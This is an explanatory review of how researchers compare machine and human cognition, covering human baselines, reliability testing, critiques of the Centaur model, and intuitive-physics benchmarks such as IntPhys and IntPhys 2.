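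A more general problem is that any test chosen because machines fail it is useful for only a limited time, which may end before researchers publish their results. In *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains*, Kriegeskorte and Mok recommended that psychologists find tasks on which people still beat the best models, so that engineers would have something to aim at. This is a sensible way to drive progress, and engineers do respond to it. The best models went from failing the ARC-AGI-3 games to mastering them within eight months.

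In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, George suggested criteria that should last longer. He argued that almost any narrow task can eventually be solved with enough data and computing power, so researchers should speak of "human-level" performance only on tests that require learning from few examples, coping with situations unlike those in training, and handling new questions or tasks. His example was a deep Q-network that played the Atari game Breakout well until someone changed the brightness of the screen.

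The first two steps are claims about people, so progress in AI doesn't affect them. The third has to be checked again for each generation of machines. The argument relies on it, because the networks' failures were the main reason for thinking that pattern recognition was not enough. A machine that succeeds may have built a model or seen enough examples to do without one.

### What the choice leaves out

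On its own, the first step of the argument supports including number and space as strongly as physics and psychology. Lake and colleagues thought that number and space might also improve machines, but did not pursue them. The evidence of early competence is particularly direct for space. Spelke and Blass cite experiments in which animals raised under controlled conditions used the geometry of their surroundings the first time they moved through them.

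Part of the explanation may be practical. Lake and colleagues said in their reply that they arrived at their ingredients through a decade of building computer models, including simulations of block towers and models of how people infer goals. In *Building machines that learn and think for themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed that physics and psychology are unusual in having mature sciences behind them, which makes it easier to design models by hand. They doubted that anyone could do the same for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. These are good practical reasons for starting with physics and psychology, but they don't show that the two domains matter more to human thought than number or space. Later test batteries have added other domains.

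Lake and colleagues explained why they said little about language. Children understand objects and agents before they master language, and the article argued that they use that understanding to work out what words mean. Researchers who understood the earlier abilities would therefore be better placed to explain language. The article also acknowledged that language greatly extends what a child can think about, and that the full project would need to have language "at its core".

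Tessler, Goodman and Frank thought this brought in language too late. *Avoiding frostbite: It helps to learn from others* describes an experiment in which 20 people played Frostbite for five minutes. Half first read a short description of the game, adapted from a caption in Lake and colleagues' article. They averaged 2,440 points, compared with 1,333 for the others, and the best of them reached 7,720 after two minutes. With ten people in each group the exact figures are unreliable, but the experiment illustrates well that people learn Frostbite quickly partly because somebody can tell them how it works.

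Lake and colleagues described children as understanding objects and agents before they learn language. Machines have since developed in the opposite order. In 2016, Lake and colleagues wrote that machines lagged "strikingly" in language. Large language models then learned to converse from enormous amounts of text, without any built-in grasp of objects or agents. This doesn't contradict the account of how children learn, but it means that a machine's fluent language is no sign that it has the abilities that supposedly come earlier.

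Causality raises a different difficulty because Lake and colleagues treated it as the glue that holds knowledge together, not as a separate domain. For example, "flammable" applies to both wood and money, but people associate it more closely with wood because of what they use wood for. People also see wings, feathers and flight as belonging together because one underlying cause explains all three.

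If that is right, a test with parts for physics, causes and minds covers two subjects and a way of reasoning about them. Asking whether a tower would have stood if someone had removed the red block tests both intuitive physics and causal reasoning, and a wrong answer could come from a failure in either. The three scores are therefore not independent evidence. Causal reasoning may still be worth testing separately, because people can work out causes in unfamiliar settings where neither physics nor psychology helps much. Lake and colleagues cite experiments in which children seek new evidence and isolate one variable at a time to find out what causes what. A separate causal test would need similar material.

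Other commentators proposed ingredients that fit none of the three domains. Güss and Dörner, in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition*, argued that a theory of thinking has to explain where goals come from, and that they come from needs such as food, company and competence. Emotions also change how people think. An angry person, for example, looks quickly, plans little and decides fast. In *Autonomous development and learning in artificial intelligence and robotics*, Oudeyer stressed curiosity. Children choose for themselves what to practise, whereas engineers had to give the deep learning systems of the time a separate objective for each task. MacLennan argued in *Benefits of embodiment* that physical understanding begins with having and moving a body, and that understanding others begins with having fears and desires of one's own.

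Lake and colleagues agreed that these things matter in the long run. Researchers could fairly easily add questions about number or space to an existing set, but curiosity is harder to test, because a machine that only answers the questions it is given has no chance to choose what to find out. It could answer every question about physics, causes and minds correctly without being curious.

Dennett and Lambert raised almost the reverse concern in *Thinking like animals or thinking like colleagues?* Apes, birds and octopuses also have sound expectations about objects and other creatures. An ape, for example, knows when a branch is too weak to hold it. On this view, the early abilities are common to animal thinking in general, and people differ in how they learn from one another and turn practical competence into explicit understanding. A machine could then do well in these domains and still lack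 much of what makes human thought distinctive.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if the first three steps are true, a high score doesn't show that a machine builds models. People may answer a question with a causal model while a machine answers it in another way, and the concession about deep learning and infants' reasoning allows for this. Patrzyk and colleagues distinguish "as-if" models, which are meant only to match people's performance on a task, from process models, which are also meant to reproduce the steps people go through. A score alone can support only the as-if description.

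In *Back to the future: The return of cognitive functionalism*, Çağlar and Hanson questioned the distinction between model building and pattern recognition. They argued that neural networks do build models, but implicit ones that emerge during learning and have no separate symbols for objects and relations. They compared this to a pitcher's skill at throwing a particular fastball, which would be difficult or impossible to write down as a set of rules but which a network could learn from practice. If they are right, we can't tell whether a machine builds models just by knowing that it is a neural network.

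Lake and colleagues largely accepted this last point. They said that a system could build models with or without recognisable symbols, and that they cared about whether it could acquire a new model quickly and then apply it to new tasks without retraining. Researchers can therefore test the distinction from a system's behaviour, but they have to test for this speed and flexibility, and a large set of similar questions about falling towers isn't enough, however difficult the questions are.

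The 2016 article describes a better test, for networks that predict how balls bounce around in a box. Lake and colleagues argued that if such a network has learned something like Newton's mechanics, its predictions should also work for more balls, balls of other shapes, and boxes of different sizes or tilted at different angles to gravity. They should even work for block towers, which obey the same laws. A network that had learned only the patterns of its original box would probably fail as the scenes became less familiar. The test works only if the researchers know what the network was trained on, which was easy to establish in 2016 but is much harder for a commercial model trained on a large part of the internet.

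## What it means to answer as people do

Saying that a machine performs like a person could mean several things. A researcher who gives people and a machine the same questions can ask whether the machine's answers are correct, whether they agree with people's answers (mistakes included), whether the machine is right every time, and whether it reaches its answers by a similar process. A machine can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

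### Correct answers and human answers

Suppose people look at 100 towers of blocks and say whether each will fall, and the majority is right about 70. A machine that simulates the physics perfectly is right about all 100, but agrees with the majority on only 70, because the majority is wrong about the other 30. A machine that copies the majority agrees with it on all 100 and is right about 70.

| Machine | Correct answers | Agreement with the majority |
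|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 100 | 70 |
| Copier of the majority | 70 | 100 |
| As accurate as the majority, with unrelated mistakes | 70 | about 58 |
| Coin tosser | about 50 | about 50 |

The 58 in the third row comes from 49 towers that the machine and the majority both get right (0.7 × 0.7) and 9 that both get wrong (0.3 × 0.3), which count as agreement because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the machine's mistakes fell only on towers that the majority got right, they would agree on 40. So a machine with exactly the majority's accuracy could agree with it on anything from 40 to 100 towers.

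Past a certain point, models may also have to agree less with people as they get better at physics. A machine that is right about 90 towers, for example, can agree with the majority on at most 80. This lower agreement is a defect only if the goal is to model people.

The numbers are invented but fairly realistic. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) showed 100 photographs of real towers to 107 people, and the average participant judged 66% of them correctly.

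Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call a machine "human-level" if it is as accurate as people and "human-like" if its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers also resemble theirs. They argue that agreement with people matters most where no outside standard exists, as with jokes or moral judgements. For mathematics, copying people's errors would be counterproductive. Whether a block tower will fall has a correct answer, but people's mistakes are also evidence of how they make the judgement. For example, both people and Battaglia's noisy simulation wrongly predicted that the delicately balanced tower would fall.

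Many tests that seem to measure whether a model agrees with people don't. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine well-known AI tests, most of them about social or moral judgement, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is labelled unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. The participants used sliders instead of picking an option, which may explain some of the mismatch, but a model with a perfect score on these tests would still often disagree with people.

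### How well people predict one another

People disagree among themselves, so nobody should expect a machine to match them perfectly. Researchers therefore calculate a human-to-human baseline, which is how well other people's answers predict one person's.

Suppose a typical person sides with the majority on 80 of the 100 towers, so the baseline is 80. The perfect solver, at 70, is less typical than an ordinary member of the group, while the copier, at 100, is more typical than any of them. The copier can beat the baseline because a majority vote cancels out individual slips, which also makes the copier a good summary of the group but a poor imitation of any one member.

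Machines and people should be measured against the same standard. If two people each side with the majority on 80% of two-choice questions, and depart from it independently, they agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Comparing a machine with the majority, but people only with one another, would therefore make the machine look better than it is.

Schulze Buschoff's team calculated baselines of this kind for tasks in intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology. They used regression, which predicts one set of answers from another, and reported R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the prediction accounts for. Predicting individuals' answers from the group's average gave an R² of 0.35 for whether a tower was stable, 0.27 for how responsible one block was for holding up the rest, and 0.86 for whether one character was trying to help or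 hinder another. A model with an R² of 0.25 would therefore be close to the human baseline on the responsibility question and far below it on the helping question.

A baseline from a small group comes out too high if researchers compare each person with an average that includes that person's own answers. In an experiment with colliding balls, only 13 or 14 people answered each question, so one person's answers would make up about 7% of that average. Averages can also hide a split. If half the group answers 0 and the other half 100, a model that answers 50 matches the average exactly but doesn't match any person. For this reason, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the whole spread of answers.

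### Getting it right every time

A machine that is right 97% of the time might repeatedly miss the same few questions, or it might make mistakes at random on any question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this reliability with easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam, which Google researchers released in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the names, wording or layout but require the same skill.

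The researchers kept only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during writing. Four people then tried each original question with only pen and paper or a plain on-screen notepad, and the researchers dropped the question's whole family unless at least three of them solved it. Eighteen models, most of them newer than those used to select the questions, then answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would succeed on all 16 tries in a family, four at each question.

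The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They would get all 16 tries right in an average of 85.8% of families, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, would do so in 92.4%. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16), so the failures must cluster in certain families.

The models' errors cluster mostly on individual questions. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would have got all four tries at a question right 83.5% of the time, but it did so 93.8% of the time. It tended either to get a question right on every try or to keep missing it. But failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same family. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78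 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together had 11. A model that fails one picture may therefore still have the skill the picture was meant to test, and a researcher who uses only one version of each question could easily misjudge whether a model has that skill.

Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final exam. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hard. On all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. No human figure is comparable to the 85.8%, because nobody asked people to answer the variants or repeat a question. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would be right on all 16 tries only about 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, but how much is unknown.

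People and models also had trouble with different questions, so the models' human-level performance wasn't human-like. Across the candidate questions, people did worst on arithmetic and rule-following (76%) and best on visual questions (84%). In the final exam, the models did better on arithmetic and rule-following (98%) than on visual questions (83%), the reverse of the human order. Only the order can be compared, because the two sets of questions differ. The models also did no better on questions that all four people had solved than on those that only three had. The exam provides little evidence about the three domains themselves, since it includes only 16 questions on everyday physics and eight on causes and counterfactuals.

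### Similar answers from a different process

A machine's answers could be correct, typical and reliable even if it produced them in a way that nobody would call thinking. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It can hold an hour's typed conversation with anyone. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each new sentence from the questioner, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and again types the next line.

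The machine replies sensibly to any remark, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. On this view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

Block thought a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. If we met Martians who talked, traded and wrote for our journals, and then found that their minds worked on quite different principles, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The lookup machine fails because its process is too poor, and that would be true even if no human had ever existed. Whether a machine reasons at all is therefore a different question from whether it reasons as people do.

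In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) replied that nobody would have to think up the answers. If a computer program could simulate a mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a gigantic table that gives the same replies. Anyone willing to call the program intelligent would then have no obvious reason not to call the table intelligent. This is a good objection to the claim that a table can never be intelligent, but it is a weaker defense of an ordinary list of answers, which need not come from such a program.

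Block's table could never exist, but a table of answers to 100 questions about towers needs only 100 entries, and a model might have memorised the answers if they were in its training data. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin, by which a model has an ability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and its success isn't due to coincidence or memorising. The obvious check is to ask new questions of the same kind, though a model can still answer them correctly by using a shortcut.

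### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

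Centaur predicted the choices of these new people better than Llama did, and better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The average negative log-likelihood, a measure on which lower is better, was 0.44 for Centaur and 0.56 for the specialised models. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% (e to the power −0.44) to the option the person chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted choices in kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, including one on logical reasoning. When it played a two-stage reward game by itself, it reproduced both the average and the spread of human behaviour. Some of its runs looked like those of people who plan with a model of the game, and others like those of people who repeat whatever was rewarded.

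Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They point out that a theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as easily as the real one, so its success doesn't explain why people show the real one. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics complain it recalls far too many digits and has superhuman reaction times.

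In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions in an experiment. For the four tasks on which it had done best, they deleted the instructions in one version and replaced them in another with an order to press J every time. Centaur's predictions got worse, but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

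Liu and Ding's result has another possible explanation. The records still showed what each person had done so far and, in at least one task, how many points each choice had earned. Someone trying to predict the next choice would reasonably trust that record over an instruction the person had plainly not been following. A third version of the test, which removed everything except the sequence of key presses, is stronger evidence for Liu and Ding's view. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks, so habits such as repeating or alternating keys must account for part of its success.

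This matters because, in the main test, Centaur sees a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Generating a whole session without seeing those choices is harder. Binz's team got good results when they tried this in three experiments, but Musslick (2025) concluded that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

The best defence of Centaur is an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts. A second language model had suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings or, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of its two parts,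 and the new rule fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The explanation is this short rule, which anyone can read and test, and Centaur helped the researchers find it by showing which choices the first rule missed.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), however, other kinds of model closely match brain data without any training on the task, so this resemblance is weak evidence of a shared process. Binz and colleagues call turning Centaur into a theory of human thought "the next step". Researchers still disagree about whether a good predictor is a useful starting point for one. The product experiment suggests that it can be, at least for simple choices.

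### Making the comparison fair

Failing a test can be as misleading about ability as passing one. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. It argues that AI researchers watch for language models that succeed without the underlying ability but mostly overlook those that have it and still fail.

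Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, concluded that no comparison between people and AI at a game can be completely fair. Researchers can still remove some of the differences, starting with the instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may get instructions and practice trials while a model has to answer without either. A model may also fail because it can't produce the required format, even when it gives the right answer the highest probability. The task itself can also differ, as it does for Centaur, which reads a written version of each experiment, while many of the people saw pictures or had limited time. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given the written versions to people, so people and Centaur have never done quite the same task.

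Time matters as well. Schulze Buschoff's participants took about eight minutes over 100 towers, or roughly five seconds each. In the psychology tasks, the researchers limited one of the models, GPT-4V, to a single token (a word or number), so it couldn't work anything out in writing. A strict limit like this could make a model look incompetent at one task and barely affect its score on another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its 16-try score from 55% to 98% on arithmetic and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions.

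Familiarity with the material is the hardest thing to equalise between people and models. Almost everyone has handled wooden blocks, while a model may have trained on millions of photographs but few diagrams of coloured shapes on a grid. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues expected the models to do better at intuitive psychology with realistic pictures of people. The format can differ too. People watched videos in the original experiment with colliding balls, but the models received a still picture with arrows showing the balls' paths, and they often misread which way the balls were moving.

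## Intuitive physics

Intuitive physics, such as knowing that a ball that rolls behind a sofa still exists, needs no teaching. School physics consists of laws that people learn in words and symbols, such as the rule that a lever balances when weight times distance is the same on both sides. A learner can have one without the other. A toddler who has never heard of a lever still has sound expectations about cups and balls. A model trained on text is more likely to have the opposite problem, because its training text repeats the laws many times but it may still misjudge a physical scene.

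*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three textbook topics: centre of mass, levers, and Newton's first law, by which an object at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. Models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures or short clips of tabletop experiments. GPT-5 did best on centre of mass (70%) and levers (76%), and o4-mini did best on the first law (85%). Some models failed on levers because they misread the small labels giving each weight. Others compared the weights on the left and right without checking that the objects were on the lever. A model can make either mistake even if it can apply the law of the lever correctly.

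In a study by Mak and colleagues, GPT-5's score on centre of mass fell from 70% to 35% when simple computer drawings replaced the matching real videos. The physical law was the same in both, so the drop must come from how the model interpreted the picture. Most scores in the study move in steps of about five points, which suggests that there were only about 20 questions of each type, so small differences between models mean little. The study also asked video generators to continue a scene from its first frame. The best of them got the lever's final position right 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. These results don't show how far any model is from people, because they only compare 2025 models with one another and with guessing.

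### What infants expect of objects

Tests of intuitive physics usually start from principles that developmental psychologists have studied in babies. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) lists the ages at which experiments have found many of these principles in babies. The ages below for cohesion and solidity come from Lake and colleagues' summary.

| Principle | An event that would break it | Age |
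|---|---|---|
| Persistence, or permanence | A toy vanishes while a screen hides it | 2–4 months |
| Continuity | A ball goes behind one pillar and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap | 2–4 months |
| Cohesion | Someone lifts a solid block and half of it stays behind | About 2 months |
| Solidity | A ball rolls through a wall | About 2 months |
| Support and stability | A box stays up with nothing under it | About 6 months |
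| Gravity and inertia | A rolling ball stops dead in the open | 8–10 months |
| Constancy of shape | A cube goes behind a screen and comes out as a cone | 10–12 months |

The first four principles are the core of the object system that Spelke described. The ages are those of the babies in particular experiments, so an ability may begin earlier. The benchmarks for machines all leave out cohesion, one of the earliest principles, and several include constancy of shape, one of the latest. A machine that fails a question about shape is therefore failing at something that two-month-olds aren't known to understand.

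### A physics engine in the head

A list of principles doesn't explain how people judge whether a particular tower will fall. Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people run a noisy mental simulation. The smallest possible tower is enough to show how this works.

Suppose a block one unit wide sits on another of the same size, shifted 0.4 units to the right. It falls only if its centre is past the edge of the lower block, which happens when the shift exceeds 0.5. So it stays up, with 0.1 to spare. But a person can't see the shift exactly. Suppose their estimates are centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mental engine takes one estimate, say 0.53, runs the physics, and the block falls. It takes another, say 0.35, and the block stays. Over many runs, the share in which it falls is

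P(estimate > 0.5) = 1 − Φ((0.5 − 0.4) / 0.2) = 1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.31,

where Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The person feels that the block will probably stay but might not. With a shift of 0.2 the chance of falling is 7%, and with a shift of 0.6, when the block really does fall, it is 69%. An exact simulation would answer 0% or 100% every time.

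If the person runs only a few simulations, their answers will also vary from one occasion to the next. With five runs of the first tower, there is a 16% chance (0.69^5) that the block falls in none of them.

Errors add up in taller towers. In a staircase of three blocks, each shifted 0.3 block widths from the one below, the centre of mass of the top two is 0.45 from the middle of the bottom block (0.3 + 0.3/2), so the tower stands. If a person misjudges each shift independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their estimate of that distance is about 0.22 (0.2 × √1.25), and the simulated tower falls in at least 41% of runs. A noisy engine can therefore predict that a balanced tower will collapse, as Battaglia's volunteers did.

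The main evidence for the hypothesis is that one simulation can answer many questions. Battaglia and colleagues also asked people which way a tower would fall, what would happen if some blocks were heavier, and which colour of block would be more likely to fall to the floor if someone bumped the table. They used the same simulation engine each time, changing only the input or the question, and its answers continued to follow people's.

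Research with infants also offers some support. Piloto and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Ernő Téglás and others in which 12-month-olds watched several objects bounce around in a container with one exit. A screen then hid the container, and one object came out. After a very short wait, the babies looked longer if that object had been far from the exit. After a longer wait, when any object could have reached the exit, distance no longer mattered, and they looked longer if the object was of the rarer kind. A model that simulates the hidden movements predicts both results.

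### Errors that noise does not explain

Noise should make people's answers vary, and near a tipping point it can bias them in one direction, as with the balanced tower, but it should not make people wrong in the same way about simple cases. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and two colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube that lay flat on a table. The ball actually leaves in a straight line, but many students drew a path that kept curving. No amount of uncertainty about the tube's position produces that curve. Defenders of the hypothesis can point to later experiments in which people who watched animations of both paths tended to pick the straight one as natural. The drawings may therefore reflect a mistaken belief about motion, separate from whatever people use when they watch things move.

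In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues reported a result that is harder to explain by mental simulation. People looking at a physical scene often rated two events together as more likely than one of the two alone. Someone who judged likelihood by counting simulations couldn't make this error, because if a ball hits the wall in 30 runs out of 100, it can't hit the wall and then land in a cup in more than 30. People who make it must be judging at least partly by something else, such as how well a description fits the scene. The simulation hypothesis is convincing for towers and similar scenes that people can watch and mentally run forward for a second or two, but the evidence doesn't support it as an account of every physical judgement.

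### From one question to a set of principles

PhysNet is the clearest example of the rival approach, and it needed about 180,000 training scenes, mainly for one question. As Piloto and colleagues point out, it predicts only from the starting picture, so it makes no predictions about the moments between the start and the outcome that a strange event could violate. General-purpose models can now be given questions about towers without special training, so PhysNet is mostly of historical interest.

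By 2018 two groups had built tests around impossible events instead. The first was Piloto's team at DeepMind, whose probe sets cover five principles: persistence, unchangeableness, continuity, solidity and containment (an object in a container moves with the container). The network trained on 100,000 ordinary videos and 100,000 control videos for each principle. The researchers then measured its surprise at 8,000 pairs of possible and impossible events. When they trained a separate network for each principle, all five showed more surprise, on average, at the impossible events. A single network trained on all the principles failed only on containment. When a container moved away and left its cube behind, this network at first predicted an empty floor, but after a few frames its predictions included the cube.

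Lake and colleagues had doubted that a fairly generic neural network could learn genuine intuitive physics, and Piloto's team offered these results as a reason to try. The results are weaker than they look because the criterion for success was a statistically significant average difference in surprise. With 8,000 pairs, a network could meet it if its measured surprise was higher for the impossible event in just 51% of them, assuming the differences follow a normal distribution. Piloto's team also tested the networks on scenes with more objects than they had trained on. On the same assumption, the reported statistics correspond to about 94% of pairs when a hidden object changed place, but only 52% when a ball skipped a gap and the scene had an extra pillar, though both count as successes. The study includes no human scores.

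### IntPhys and its two scores

Riochet and colleagues built IntPhys, which uses videos to test understanding of object permanence, constancy of shape and continuity. The videos come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. In a typical set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two. The number of objects stays the same in the possible videos and changes in the impossible ones. The researchers made each impossible video by joining the beginning of one possible video to the end of the other. The possible and impossible pairs therefore contain the same frames, and no single frame shows whether a video is possible.

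A model rates the plausibility of each video, and the researchers compute two scores from these ratings. For the relative score, the model only has to rate the two possible videos in a set higher, in total, than the two impossible ones. The absolute score is the chance that a possible video gets a higher rating than an impossible one when both are drawn at random from the whole test.

The absolute score is much more demanding. Suppose a model's surprise is 2 for the possible video and 3 for the impossible one in a simple scene, and 7 and 8 in a cluttered scene. The model gets both scenes right on the relative score. But its surprise is higher for the possible cluttered video (7) than for the impossible simple one (3), so on the absolute score it gets only three of the four comparisons between possible and impossible videos right. To do well, a model has to separate surprise at a broken principle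 from the ordinary difficulty of predicting a busy scene.

People judged one video at a time, so their results are more comparable to the absolute score. Riochet's team paid 540 people online to rate 40 videos each, which took about seven minutes. The table gives their error rates and those of one of the two early networks the team tested. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Principle | People, event in view | People, event hidden | Network, event in view | Network, event hidden |
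|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 18% | 30% | 37% | 50% |
| Constancy of shape | 22% | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| Continuity | 28% | 47% | 46% | 50% |

The network learned nothing useful about hidden events. Its relative error on object permanence was 7% when the event was in view but 52% when a screen hid it, so it was mostly detecting sudden changes in the picture.

People did surprisingly badly as well. They scored close to chance when a hidden object jumped ahead on its path. In some videos an object disappeared behind one screen and reappeared after the next. The researchers suspect that people missed this because they only checked that the number of objects was the same at the start and end. This is a sensible shortcut for someone with ten seconds per video, but it doesn't involve simulating the physics. People's errors also make "human level" on IntPhys a low bar for hidden events.

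### A clue in the picture noise

Video predictors later did extremely well on IntPhys, with V-JEPA scoring 98% on the relative comparison. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, found a reason to distrust such scores. Each computer-generated video contains random noise of one or two shades of grey out of 255, too faint for a viewer to notice. When Riochet's team joined two videos to make an impossible one, the noise pattern changed at the join.

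Reusing the same frames was a precaution that removed one shortcut but created another. Villar-Corrales's team wrote a detector that exploits the new shortcut by comparing the two videos in a pair and picking the one whose still background changes more when they diverge. It has no model of objects or movement, yet it identified the impossible video in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

The team then rebuilt the videos so that the noise runs smoothly across the join and only the physical event differs. One version of V-JEPA 2 fell from 87% to 69%, and a newer model, V-JEPA 2.1, fell from 92% to 65%. The team's own predictor scored highest on the rebuilt test, at 70.8%, down from 99.4% on the original. Drops of about 20 to 30 points after a change nobody can see leave little reason to rely on the old results, though they don't prove that every high score depended on the noise. The new scores are still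 well above chance. The team's predictor did best on continuity (82%) and worse on permanence (66%) and shape (64%), whereas people tested in 2018 found continuity the hardest principle.

### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,416 realistic videos covering permanence, immutability (objects keep their form), continuity and solidity. In one set of four videos, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should bounce off it rather than go straight through. If there is no brick, the ball should go straight on rather than swerve. A model therefore can't judge whether a video is possible from the brick or the ball's path alone. The crucial moment is always hidden, sometimes because the camera turns away and back.

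Three people rated each video, and their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time on the main set and 92.4% on the held-out set, which has moving cameras and cluttered scenes throughout. On the main set, the best models of mid-2025 scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6%. Even these scores overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues tried several prompts and settings for each model and reported the best run.

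The human figure also overstates how accurate individual people are, because it is based on majority votes. If the raters' mistakes were independent, each person would need to be right only about 89% of the time to produce a majority score of 96.4%, and 83% of the time to produce the held-out score. Majority voting may account for part of the improvement over the people in the IntPhys study.

A model can fail IntPhys 2 for reasons other than a poor grasp of physics. It has to remember what was behind the obstacle, and many models take in only a sample of the frames, though giving them more frames usually made them perform worse. The wording of the question also had a large effect, and one model couldn't follow an instruction to answer with 0 or 1. Even so, it's fair to compare models with people, who also lose sight of the objects but remember what was there.

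### Where the newest models stand

Chatbots have improved a good deal since then. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores on IntPhys 2 of 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. The figures come from a public dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that tests the leading models itself so that all of them face the same tasks, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. GPT-6 Astra's score is about 60% of the way from guessing to the majority answer of three people, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It still makes about six times as many mistakes as that majority, though the gap to a single person is probably smaller.

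The main set's answers are public, so models may have memorised them. Researchers can check for this using Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, which has 344 held-out videos with private answers. They can find out a model's score on these videos only by submitting its responses.

The video predictors haven't made the same progress. In the November 2026 tests by Villar-Corrales's team, none did reliably better than guessing on IntPhys 2, even when shown both videos of a pair. The original IntPhys had the opposite result, in that V-JEPA seemed to have mastered it while chatbots were near chance.

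Models fail most clearly on solidity. On another test, InfLevel, the best video predictor got 81% of pairs right on continuity, but no predictor beat guessing on solidity or gravity. On IntPhys 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored lower on solidity (56%) and continuity (55%) than on permanence and immutability (59–64%). Villar-Corrales's team gives only overall IntPhys 2 scores for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so these two may have different weaknesses.

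The team's own benchmark, IntPhys-X, tests whether a model can connect video with sound. In the simpler tasks, a model might be given the sound of three drumbeats and have to choose between a video with two strikes and one with three. Other tasks depend on timing, on the size or material of an object, or on where a sound comes from. In the harder tasks, the model first has to learn from video with sound which sound goes with which action. It then has to predict from new sounds alone how the scene will end.

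| Task | People | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events, computer-made clips | 98.7% | 55.8% |
| Number of events, real clips | 99.3% | 78.2% |
| Timing, computer-made clips | 95.0% | 55.2% |
| Timing, real clips | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| Size, computer-made clips | 89.9% | 65.8% |
| Size, real clips | 91.3% | 69.5% |
| Material, computer-made clips | 96.6% | 58.5% |
| Material, real clips | 93.5% | 79.0% |
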